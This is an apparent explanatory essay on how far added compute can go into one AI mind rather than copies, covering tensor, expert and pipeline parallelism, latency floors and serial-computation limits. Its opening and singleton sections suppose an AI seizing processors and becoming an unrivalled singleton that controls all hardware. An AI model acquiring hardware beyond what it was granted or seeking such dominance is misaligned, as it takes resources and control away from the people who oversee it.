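# Can a single AI mind absorb more compute? Integration, copying and the engineering limits

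## What it would mean for one mind to take in more compute

The companies that build AI systems keep adding computer chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending on hardware by a factor of about 2.5. At those rates, the industry would have ten times its present computing power in under two years. An AI that could buy or seize processors for itself might achieve a tenfold increase sooner.

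Suppose an AI system that runs on eight chips today gets eighty. It could try to use the other seventy-two to think faster, to become a larger neural network, to gather experience in more places at once and learn from all of it, or to run nine more copies of itself. Copying is by far the easiest of these, but it does not obviously make anything smarter. Genewein and colleagues point out that more instances of the same system do not make the individual model more intelligent, although an organisation of such instances may be much more capable than any one of them. The open question is how much of the added compute can go into one mind, and how much can only go into more minds.

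Compute here means processing capacity, or the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs for a task. A mind, in the functional sense, is something that takes in information, works on it and makes decisions. Whether such a thing is conscious is a separate question.

### What a running model consists of

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed during use. The computer runs an input through the network's layers in order, and one complete run is called a forward pass. In a language model, each forward pass produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The computer adds that token to the text and runs the network again to produce the next one.

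An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand forward passes, and in ordinary operation each pass can start only after the previous one has finished. The serial depth of a task is the number of steps that have to happen in order.

A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, including the question, any documents and its own reasoning so far. A copy is a separate running instance of the same weights with its own context. Two copies start with the same knowledge and skills, but they have different information as soon as they read different things. If one copy reads that a bridge has closed, the other keeps planning routes across it until it receives a message about the closure.

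People often confuse two properties of the links that carry messages. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay before a message arrives. Light takes about 13 milliseconds to cross 4,000 kilometres, so even a one-word message needs at least that long to travel that far. Engineers can increase bandwidth by laying more cable. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the physical limits on very large computers, Sandberg (1999) quotes a saying he credits to David Clark, that "bandwidth problems can be cured with money". More spending cannot reduce latency below the limit set by the speed of light.

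### Four uses for ten times the hardware

The simplest use of more compute seems to be faster thought. If more chips share the arithmetic of each forward pass, each token comes sooner, provided the chips can exchange partial results quickly enough. Genewein and colleagues distinguish speeding up the sequence, which they call depth, from doing more in parallel, which they call breadth. Breadth might mean running ten lines of reasoning side by side and then combining them. They expect diminishing returns but still count processing speed as a major advantage over biological brains. They also say that ten times the thinking need not produce ten times the result. Even with more compute, brute-force search fails on nearly every problem beyond toy ones, including chess, where progress came from better guesses about where to search.

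Compute can also go into a larger network. More weights can hold more knowledge and may support abilities that the smaller network lacked, but they have to be trained, and the training data has to grow along with the network. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, outperformed larger models that were trained on too little data for their size. A larger network also needs more compute for every forward pass, which leaves less for faster thought. Genewein and colleagues suspect that model sizes may grow more slowly than compute for roughly this reason, since long reasoning with a very large model takes a lot of compute.

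Learning from more places at once is the use of extra compute that has no good human counterpart. Suppose the same network runs at ten sites. Each site uses its own experience to compute a gradient, a long list of small corrections to the weights. The system averages the ten gradients and sends the result to every site, so one set of weights learns from all ten. The instances must be alike, because a correction to one network's weights doesn't apply to a network with different weights. Sharing raw experience requires less similarity, but Genewein and colleagues note in passing that watching is sometimes not enough for learning to act. A recording of another driver shows what that driver did, but not what would have happened if the learner had turned the wheel.

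More compute can also be used to run more copies of an AI. A computer can duplicate an AI exactly, including its memory, and can start, halt and resume the copies as needed. The copies don't have to exchange anything unless they are working on the same problem, such as a single proof. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the last decade held for another decade, effective compute (hardware growth multiplied by gains in algorithms) would rise ten-billionfold. For each instance running today, that would be enough to run more instances than there are people. It is natural to do this calculation in copies because no other way of converting compute into minds avoids the need for a theory of how a single mind scales.

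In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a related list of three forms that a superintelligence might take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and works best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

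The four uses correspond loosely but helpfully to Bostrom's forms. Faster thought leads towards speed superintelligence, and copies lead towards collective superintelligence. A larger network is the most likely route to quality superintelligence, though success isn't guaranteed. Learning from more places matches none of the forms but could contribute to any of them. Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually build the others, so they differ only in what they can do directly. An AI that could use new hardware only to copy itself might still have the copies design a larger network.

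The guide argues that a faster mind is mostly better than a larger group. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one. A collective needs a task that can be divided, has more communication overhead, and cannot produce any single piece of work as quickly. The guide infers that a comparable speed intelligence can match a collective at anything, though groups whose members know different things and try different approaches may be an exception. That exception is doubtful, since one fast mind could try the approaches in turn. It looks weaker still for copies that share all their weights, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open research question whether a homogeneous group of language models gains anything from being a group beyond parallel work.

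However, the argument depends heavily on the word "comparable". It compares one mind at ten times the speed with ten minds at normal speed, as if an AI with ten times the hardware could choose either. Often it can't, because it can run ten copies as soon as it has the chips, but a tenfold speed-up may be impossible however much hardware it has.

### One agency need not be one mind

All this matters most for an AI with no rivals left, because it could have every processor. This situation is usually called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent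 space colonies were close enough to interfere.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not require a single mind. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and nobody would call a republic of several billion citizens one mind. A world of separate individuals who had all come to hold the same basic values could also be a singleton. Bostrom even allows for a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another, spreads because joining benefits them, and eventually coordinates everybody. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and may contain many different agents with their own goals. He adds that a machine singleton might deliberately increase its internal diversity if that served its goals.

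A single mind also need not be a singleton, as every human being shows. Knowing that an AI has become a singleton tells us that it has final authority, but not whether one intellect or a billion does its thinking. People disagree about whether an AI in that position would prefer to grow or to make copies of itself.

A hive mind falls between a single mind and a crowd. *The Universe of Minds* (2014), a survey of ways to classify possible minds, reproduces a list by the writer Kevin Kelly that distinguishes a hive mind from a "global mind". Kelly's global mind is a large mind built out of brains that are individually "subcritical", which seems to mean that none of them would be a mind alone. His hive mind is a large mind whose components are all minds already.

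The distinction applies fairly well to AI. One network spread across eighty chips is closer to Kelly's global mind, because a chip that holds one-eightieth of the network can do nothing by itself. Ten copies of a network can each run alone, but they become a hive mind if they share enough information and purpose to act as one agent.

The philosophers Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, doubt that there is a sharp line between a group of agents and a single one. They distinguish two ways agents can merge. Under rational unity, the group shares beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation to the point where it behaves as a single rational agent. Under phenomenological unity, the members share experiences, so that in some sense they see or feel the same thing. Both come in degrees, depending on how much the members share and for how long. Couples can maintain a good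 deal of rational unity over long periods, but states mostly cannot, and Danaher and Petersen think it is often implausible to treat a nation as one agent, given how much its citizens quarrel. Rational unity is the kind that matters for what a system can do with more processors, and a system could have plenty of it regardless of what, if anything, it experiences.

If unity comes in degrees, a collective might gradually become a single mind. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, Bostrom asks whether the internet could become more than the backbone of "a loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and come to house "an emerging unified super-intellect". He calls the idea seemingly fanciful. But if the question makes sense, loose collectives and unified intellects lie on one scale, and a system could move along it by becoming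 steadily more integrated, without anyone adding a new kind of part.

### Whether the news arrives in time

A practical way to place a system on that scale is to test whether information in one part can change another part's decision in time to matter.

Suppose an AI runs the cranes at two ports, with one copy in Rotterdam and another in Singapore. A camera in Rotterdam detects a crack in a crane ten seconds before the Singapore copy is due to lift a container with a crane of the same model. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to get there, so there is time to stop the lift. But the Rotterdam copy may not realise that the Singapore copy needs to know, the message may sit in a queue behind hours of video, or it may arrive promptly in a context so crowded that the Singapore copy doesn't use it. The first failure is perhaps the most difficult, because sending everything uses up the bandwidth,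 but a copy can't choose what to send without knowing what the others need.

The deadline depends on the decision rather than the system, so the same system can act as a single mind over some matters and as many minds over others. Sandberg observes that a minute's delay is usually acceptable for an e-mail but not for a frame of video. The reading group's guide gives the example of Target, the American retail chain. If somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react as fast as any individual would, but the company as a whole does no thinking in that moment. Any intelligence the company contributes comes from procedures and incentives it set up months or years before. Target therefore passes the test over months but not over seconds.

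A system can pass this test without being one agent. Two rival traders who watch each other's bids pass easily, because what one knows soon affects what the other does, but they are still rivals. The test measures integration, meaning how far information spreads, and a hive mind also needs a common purpose.

### Serial work and delay

Suppose every part does get the news at once. Some work still will not split, and the standard way to calculate the cost is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who put forward the argument in 1967. Let f be the share of a job that has to run in sequence and N the number of processors that divide up the rest. Then

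speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / N)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor, and 5 of those minutes are strictly serial. Ten processors cut the other 95 minutes to 9.5, so the job takes 14.5 minutes and runs 6.9 times faster. With a hundred processors it takes 5.95 minutes, a speed-up of 16.8, and with a thousand the speed-up is 19.6. Adding processors doesn't shorten the 5 serial minutes, so the speed-up can approach 20 but never exceed it.

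A serial share of 5% limits the speedup this much only if the job stays the same size. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger jobs. If the run still takes 100 minutes, with 5 of them serial, and ten processors work through the other 95, they complete 955 minutes' worth of work, which is 9.55 times as much as one processor would. So the same ten processors give a factor of 6.9 if the AI uses them to reach the same answer sooner, and 9.55 if it uses them to produce a more ambitious answer in the same time. The lower figure is the relevant one for a mind that has to respond quickly.

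Neither formula includes the time processors spend exchanging messages. In practice, each new processor adds some communication, and past a certain point the extra messages take more time than the new processor saves, so adding it slows the job down.

How serious the messages are depends on how long they take compared with the work they interrupt. Sandberg puts this into a single number, here called the delay ratio:

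S = length / (signal speed × step time)

Length is the distance across the system, and step time is how long one processing step takes. S is the number of steps a part completes while it waits for a signal from the far side. For a human brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, signals at 100 metres per second and a neural step of a thousandth of a second, which makes S about 1. For an ordinary microprocessor in 1999 he gives 0.01 to 0.001, so signals crossed the chip in a small fraction of a step, though he warned that the delay was becoming more of a problem. These figures are rough, and a later essay on the same theme, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives 0.1 to 10 for the brain and about 0.3 for a chip, assuming signals on the chip move at a tenth of the speed of light.

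The value of S is only as reliable as the choice of step. Sandberg gives the internet an S of about 3, slightly above the human mind, assuming a length of a thousand kilometres and signals close to lightspeed. That figure requires a step of around a millisecond. If a step is instead one nanosecond processor cycle, S is over three million.

The same ambiguity arises with a language model. Suppose a model produces fifty tokens a second, so each token takes 20 milliseconds. It runs across two data centres 4,000 kilometres apart, joined by a fibre that carries signals at two-thirds of the speed of light, so a message between them also takes 20 milliseconds. If the two sites run separate copies that exchange messages after each token, S is 1, as in a brain. If they instead share the layers of one network, the relevant step is a single layer. With a hundred layers, each step takes a fifth of a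 millisecond, and S is 100. S is higher on the same hardware and over the same distance because one tightly knit network divides the work much more finely than two copies exchanging messages.

A single mind can have a high S. The human brain as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds, far more slowly than its neurons fire, yet people can still catch a falling cup. Sandberg's explanation is that fast local modules handle most perception and movement on their own, while slower systems that span many modules correct them. He conjectures that more levels of this kind would allow much larger minds that are still unified at the top. The top level would have to be slow, however. If every part of an AI has to keep pace with every other part, S must stay near 1, and the AI must get smaller as its steps get shorter. Sandberg's limits on the size of a mind come from this constraint.

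## Running one model across more chips

When a neural network runs on several chips, no chip can get far ahead of the others. If the network's weights are fixed, adding chips doesn't make it larger. The extra hardware can only finish each forward pass sooner or run more passes in parallel.

More chips speed up a pass mainly because they can divide up the work of reading the model's weights from memory. An ordinary language model uses nearly all its weights for every token, so the chips have to read them again each time. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives formulas for how long this takes. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. NVIDIA's H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so a single H100 would need 42 milliseconds per token to read the weights, even if it had room for them all. The arithmetic for that token takes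 only about 0.14 milliseconds. Eight chips that each read an eighth of the weights would need about 5 milliseconds, plus the time they spend exchanging results.

### Three ways to divide a forward pass

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. The attention part draws in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Between layers, a token is a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, the list has 16,384 entries and takes up about 33 kilobytes.

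Tensor parallelism splits every layer across all the chips. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying the token's list of numbers by large tables of weights, and each resulting number is a sum of thousands of products. Suppose two chips each hold half the weights behind one such number. One chip's share adds up to 3.1 and the other's to −1.4, so the true value is 1.7. If the next step turns negative numbers into zero, as some networks do, and each chip applied it to its own share, the results would add up to 3.1 instead. So the chips have to add their shares before either can go on. Engineers call this operation, in which many chips add up their partial results and each receives the total, an all-reduce.

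The usual arrangement needs two all-reduces per layer, one after each part (*KernelSight-LM*, 2026). Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it needs 252 all-reduces in sequence for each token. Very fine splits need more, and Erdil counts four per layer when the number of chips is large.

A common method is the ring all-reduce, which arranges n chips in a circle and cuts the data into n pieces. Each chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After n − 1 steps, every chip holds the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then travel round the circle for another n − 1 steps, until every chip has all of them. Each step moves one nth of the data, so the amount each chip sends is

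2(n − 1)/n × the size of the data

For eight chips, that is 1.75 times the size, and it stays below 2 however many chips you add. But the number of steps keeps growing, from 14 with eight chips to 142 with seventy-two.

In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, a survey of the networks that link AI chips, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate how much bandwidth Llama 3.1 405B needs. The model can process thousands of tokens from a long prompt together, because it already has them all. For 8,192 tokens, the data to be combined comes to 268 megabytes, and each of eight chips has to send 470 megabytes per all-reduce. To finish in one or two milliseconds, a chip needs a link that carries 235 to 470 gigabytes a second.

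When the model writes an answer, it processes one new token at a time, so each all-reduce handles only 33 kilobytes. At 400 gigabytes a second, a chip can send its share in about 0.14 microseconds (millionths of a second), much less than any all-reduce takes from start to finish. Extra bandwidth is therefore almost useless here, because fixed delay accounts for most of the time. Xu and colleagues assume that a token should take 10 to 25 milliseconds and that communication may use a tenth of that. This leaves 4 to 10 microseconds for each of the 252 all-reduces.

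Expert parallelism applies to models whose feed-forward parts consist of many separate blocks, called experts. Each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, chooses eight out of 256 for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so each layer with experts needs two transfers, one to send each token's list of numbers to the chips that hold its experts and one to collect the results. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a chip with 512 tokens sends out 59 megabytes and gets about as much back. Finishing that exchange in one millisecond takes 117 gigabytes a second, and finishing it in half a millisecond takes 235.

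Erdil finds that expert parallelism needs far less communication between chips than tensor parallelism, because a token visits eight experts whether the model occupies 16 chips or 256. But a single line of thought can use at most eight of the 256 experts in any layer for its current token, and the chips that hold the other 248 are idle unless other tokens arrive.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a block of consecutive layers. One group might compute layers 1 to 63 of Llama 3.1 405B and send the 33-kilobyte list to a second group, which computes layers 64 to 126. The network then carries one message between the groups and a very small one returning the new token to the first group. Engineers often combine the methods. Meta ran this model on sixteen H100s, with tensor parallelism inside each eight-chip server and a pipeline between the two servers.

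### The latency floor

With tensor parallelism, the all-reduces set a minimum time per token, however fast the chips are:

time per token ≥ layers × all-reduces per layer × time per all-reduce

*MCCL* (Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues, 2026) measures this delay on a network of ordinary computers. The team linked 24 of the more than 200 Mac Studios at Skywalker Sound, a film audio company, to train neural networks while the artists were away. Over the Macs' 10-gigabit Ethernet, a message and its reply take 0.59 milliseconds. The team didn't run a language model across the machines, but the measured delay is enough to estimate how fast one could run. A model with 32 layers would need 64 all-reduces per token, which at 0.59 milliseconds each would take 38 milliseconds. That limits the model to 26 tokens a second, even if the arithmetic took no time. Faster processors wouldn't raise that limit, and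 neither would a cable with ten times the bandwidth but the same delay.

If the chips are 1,000 kilometres apart, light in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel between them, so a round trip takes 10. At one round trip each, the same 64 all-reduces take 640 milliseconds, which limits the model to 1.6 tokens a second, slower than ordinary speech. If both sites sent their partial sums at the same moment, each all-reduce would need only one crossing, and the limit would double to about 3 tokens a second.

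Links inside a single rack are thousands of times faster. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system of 72 chips. A small all-reduce among four chips took 11.0 microseconds with NVIDIA's older ring software and 2.37 with the team's new software. With the new software, each chip writes its partial result directly into the memory of all the others, and the receiving chip checks for the data itself instead of waiting for a separate signal that every chip is ready, as earlier methods did.

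The table applies the formula to these links, with two all-reduces per layer.

| Link | One all-reduce | Most tokens per second, 32 layers | Most tokens per second, 126 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites 1,000 km apart | 10 ms | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Macs on Ethernet | 0.59 ms | 26 | 6.7 |
| Rack, older ring software | 11.0 µs | 1,420 | 361 |
| Rack, new software | 2.37 µs | 6,590 | 1,670 |
| Rack, hardware minimum | 1.404 µs | 11,100 | 2,830 |

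The last row comes from an estimate of the least time the hardware could take. It consists of two trips between a chip's processing units and its own cache, at 0.306 microseconds each, and one write to another chip, at 0.792 microseconds. Shen and colleagues call this the "speed of light" for the system, but the term is figurative, since real light would travel more than 200 metres during the write alone. The delay between distant sites comes mostly from distance, but the delay inside a rack comes mostly from electronics, so better engineering can still reduce it. *flash-comm* (2026), published in November, addresses this delay on eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips.

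A real model runs well below these limits because it also has to read its weights. The new software cut the time between tokens by only 8.7% for a 70-billion-weight Llama model running on four chips. With so few chips, the all-reduces took up a small part of that time.

The floor applies to each forward pass rather than each token, so getting several tokens from one pass partly avoids it. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that one. The acceptance rule ensures that the text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per pass on average. The gain in speed is smaller, since drafting takes time too.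 Erdil calculates that the method raises the speed of Llama 3 70B by 66% at the same cost per token and doubles that of Llama 3.1 405B.

### When more chips stop helping

Each added chip shortens the reading of the weights, but it may also lengthen the all-reduces. Erdil combines the two effects. His simplest version assumes that each hop between chips takes a microsecond and that the number of chips in each all-reduce grows with the square root of the total. For N chips, this gives

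time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + weights in bytes / (N × memory speed)

For Llama 3 70B on H100s, the formula gives 42 milliseconds per token with one chip, 6.5 with eight and 4.3 with 26. With a hundred chips the time rises to 6.2 milliseconds, hardly faster than with eight. The model is fastest with 26 chips, at 234 tokens a second, so even an owner who didn't care about cost would stop there.

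Larger models can use more chips, but their shortest possible time per token is longer. Erdil's rule of thumb is that this time grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large takes about twice as long. Google's published measurements for PaLM fit this well. The models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, respectively.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study of hardware limits, is more optimistic about large groups of chips. Davies and colleagues calculate that one user of Llama 3.1 405B could get 86 tokens a second from 8 chips, 290 from 32 and 776 from 128, so sixteen times as many chips give nine times the speed. Most of the disagreement with Erdil comes from the assumed delay, which Davies and colleagues set at 1.5 microseconds for every group of more than 16 chips, while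 in Erdil's formula it keeps growing as the group grows.

The newer measurements favour Davies and colleagues. With 64 chips, the best all-reduces that Shen and colleagues tested stayed within about 70% of the hardware minimum. They took roughly 2.4 microseconds, barely longer than with four chips. Using 2.4 microseconds instead of 1.5 in the NVIDIA calculation still gives about 610 tokens a second on 128 chips. Erdil's peak at 26 chips therefore reflects older links. As long as the delay stays constant, adding chips never slows the model down, but its speed levels off because more chips can't shorten the waiting. Even with the original 1.5 microseconds, waiting takes up 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds per token at 128 chips. Davies and colleagues expect well-designed hardware to pass 2,000 tokens a second for one user, but think 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter contexts or a less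 sequential way of producing text.

### The largest tightly linked groups

Delays of a few microseconds are possible only among chips that share a special network. The NVL72's links carry 130 terabytes a second in total, or about 1.8 per chip. A fast adapter for the ordinary network between servers carries 0.1 terabytes a second, and several chips may have to share it. Erdil infers from NVIDIA's software that each doubling of the number of servers in an all-reduce also adds about 10 microseconds of delay. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) likewise reports that in tests on a supercomputer, NVIDIA's software was fast inside a server but slowed down badly across several.

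Manufacturers have responded by tightly linking larger groups of chips. Xu and colleagues list Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which joins 384 chips with optical links, and a 512-chip design called UPN 512. NVIDIA has announced a 576-chip system. Google's Ironwood is the largest, at 9,216 chips.

These numbers aren't directly comparable, though. In an NVL72, any chip can reach any other through one layer of switches. Ironwood's chips form a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect, and each chip has direct links only to its neighbours. If the grid were a cube, it would have about 21 chips along each side, and a message to the farthest chip would pass through about 30 links. A system this large is useful for training, for very large models and for serving many people, but an all-reduce across all its chips would be slow. Xu and colleagues treat a group of 16 chips as enough for one user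 of Llama 3.1 405B.

### More answers, but not faster ones

Pipeline parallelism avoids most of this delay because it sends so few messages. Sasso and colleagues estimate that it adds about 0.3 milliseconds per boundary on the Macs. Splitting a model into two halves 1,000 kilometres apart would add about 10 milliseconds per token, 5 in each direction. Tensor parallelism over the same distance would add two and a half seconds per token for Llama 3.1 405B.

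But a pipeline doesn't make an answer arrive sooner. Suppose a group of chips runs all the layers of a model in 20 milliseconds, and the owner adds an identical group 1,000 kilometres away to take over half the layers. The first group works for 10 milliseconds, the list travels for 5, the second group works for 10, and the new token travels back for 5. The user waits 30 milliseconds per token instead of 20. While one group works on this user's token, the other can't work for the same user, because the next pass needs the token still being computed.

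With three users, both groups are always busy. Each user gets 33 tokens a second, down from 50, but together they get 100, twice what one group could produce. Davies and colleagues likewise find that pipelining raises total output without reducing any user's delay. Erdil adds that giving each group its own copy of the model is usually simpler, since copies that serve different users don't exchange data. A pipeline is worth using mainly when the model is too big for one group.

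Batching has a similar effect within one group of chips. Once a chip has read a weight from memory, it can use that weight for many users' tokens before it reads the next. On an H100, the arithmetic for about 300 tokens takes as long as one reading of the weights, so in the simplest case serving 300 users takes little more time than serving one. In practice, each user's context also takes up memory, and traffic between chips grows with the batch. Batching doesn't speed up any one user's output, because each new token still requires a full reading of the weights.

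Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B can give a single user 776 tokens a second. The same chips can instead produce 337,000 tokens a second in total if they serve many users at 28 tokens a second each. A single AI could use that capacity to pursue thousands of lines of thought at once. It would produce over 400 times as much text as with a single line, but each line would advance at less than a twenty-seventh of the speed.

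### What speed costs

AI companies now sell serial speed as a separate product, which gives some idea of its cost. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's strongest generally available model, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, or $80 in fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times faster. Anthropic's developer guide, *Fast mode*, attributes the gain to "a faster inference configuration" of the same model, with no change in its intelligence or capabilities. Fast mode increases the rate at which tokens appear but doesn't shorten the wait for the first one.

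A fast instance produces 2.5 times as many tokens per second as an ordinary one, and each token costs twice as much, so it costs five times as much per second to run. The same money would pay for five ordinary copies, which together would produce twice as many tokens as the fast one. Giving up half the output to get a single line of thought can easily be worth it for a task in which every step depends on the last.

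The premium used to be much higher. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it charged six times the normal price for the same 2.5-times speed-up (Willison, 2026). The fall in price suggests that ordinary service is well above the latency floor, in a range where a modest speed-up is still affordable. It doesn't prove that speed became three times cheaper to provide, because prices also reflect competition and demand, and these are two different models.

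The cost per token rises steeply as speed approaches its limit. In Erdil's estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, an economical setup uses 8 H100s to serve 58 users at 61 tokens a second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The highest speed he finds is 122 tokens a second, with 48 chips serving one user. At his rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $219 per million tokens, more than 160 times as much for twice the speed.

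### The same answer, sooner

A model split by tensor parallelism is about as integrated as a system of many chips can be. Llama 3.1 405B combines the work of all its chips 252 times for every token. The model still computes the same function as it would on one large chip. The chips may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding and occasionally change which of two closely ranked words the model picks, but this doesn't make the answer better.

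Extra speed does help against a deadline. In the ten seconds before the crane in Singapore lifts its container, a model running at 50 tokens a second can write 500 tokens of reasoning, and one running at 776 can write 7,760. The faster model may work out that the crack in Rotterdam matters while the slower one is still going through its checklist. With more time, the slower model would reach the same conclusion. Extra speed doesn't help with a problem that the model can't solve however long it reasons.

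## Several streams of reasoning that share one memory

The simplest way for an AI to use more compute than a quick answer needs is to reason for longer. The model writes intermediate steps into its context and uses them to write the next ones. This work is serial because each token depends on the tokens before it.

Written tokens also carry results back to the start of the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention and feed-forward parts. In a new pass, the attention part of layer 40 can use layer 39's output for earlier tokens, but nothing from any higher layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so a conclusion that emerges only at the top can go through all of them again only after the model has put it into a token. A thousand tokens of reasoning can chain 126,000 layers in this way. A thousand copies that each run a single pass do about as much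 arithmetic, but none of them chains more than 126 layers.

### Problems that may have no parallel shortcut

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of logic gates can solve any problem in this class with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. These circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output whatever value most of their inputs have. The proof assumes that the model stores its numbers with limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

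Merrill and Sabharwal link the limit to parallelism, the main reason for the transformer's success. Engineers can train transformers on huge clusters because each pass consists of a few wide steps that many processors can share, but so few steps can't contain a long chain in which each step depends on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits in any design that scales equally well.

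Writing tokens gets around this, because the number of steps can then grow with the problem. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer that reads its own output back can go beyond TC⁰. Repetition alone is not enough, though. Liu and colleagues also prove that diffusion models, which refine a whole image over many steps, stay within TC⁰ no matter how many steps they take, provided the network inside them is itself in TC⁰.

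The hypothesis is that progress on reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of changing systems requires more serial computation, which more parallel computation can't replace. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others. More processors therefore speed up a stack of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even when both take the same total work.

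It is often difficult to tell which kind of problem one has, because a job that looks purely serial can have a much faster parallel shortcut. Suppose each page of a 1,024-page book names another page to turn to, and we want to know where a reader who starts on page 1 will be after 1,024 turns. A single reader has to make every turn. But if each page has its own clerk, each clerk can ask the clerk of the named page where that page leads, and so learn where two turns lead. Each clerk then asks the clerk of the page two turns ahead and learns where four turns lead. The number of turns doubles with each round, so after ten rounds every clerk knows where 1,024 turns lead.

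Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems need, distinguish two classes of yes-or-no problems that matter here. P contains those that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NC contains those that many processors working together can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that length, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length itself. The page-turning puzzle is in NC.

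The circuit value problem asks for the output of a circuit of logic gates on given inputs. It is in P, since one processor can work through the gates in order. But nobody has found a trick like the clerks' for it. A clerk can summarize a thousand turns with a single page number. A summary of what a thousand layers of gates do together may need an entry for every combination of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of entries. The problem is also P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem in P. Theorists keep finding more P-complete problems. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (October 2026) adds one about a grid in which each cell repeatedly takes the most common value around it.

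Most theorists believe that P contains problems outside NC, but the question still appears to be open in early December 2026. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026), also from October, states only that NC lies within P. Proofs about what circuits can't do are rare and weak. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports in *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* that until November, the known lower bounds on the number of gates for comparable problems were only proportional to the input's length. An OpenAI preprint from that month appears to prove a slightly higher bound for checking whether a list contains duplicates, but specialists have yet to confirm it. Even that bound would apply only to the number of gates, whereas parallel speed depends on the number of layers.

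Some caution about the majority view that P and NC differ seems sensible, because several similar beliefs have just turned out to be false. In October, AI-generated algorithms refuted three widely held conjectures about the difficulty of particular problems, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discuss in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel*. Gasarch had noted earlier that no theorem tied any of the three to an entire class of problems, as one does for P versus NP. The belief that P and NC differ does have this support, through the circuit value problem. That isn't proof, but it makes the belief harder to dismiss by analogy with the three refuted conjectures.

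Liu and colleagues state that they assume P and NC differ, and their claims about particular problems depend on that assumption. They add that a problem can be serial in the worst case while most of the instances people care about have shortcuts, and that a parallel method may find an approximate answer that is good enough. Extra processors can also speed up a P-complete problem, up to a point. One processor takes a million rounds to evaluate a circuit with 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates. A thousand processors take 1,000 rounds, but adding another thousand would not reduce that further.

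### Reading a thought before it is finished

Most hard tasks mix serial and parallel work, so it makes sense to run several lines of reasoning at once and let each use what the others find. Usually, separate copies of a model do this by sending messages when they finish a piece of work. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) and *Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025) present more closely integrated designs, in which several streams of text from the same model share one working memory.

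The shared memory is the attention cache. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. For a later token, it computes another list, called a query, compares it with the keys of earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, and then takes in their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the model stores them instead of computing them again. The cache therefore holds what the model has computed about its context in every layer.

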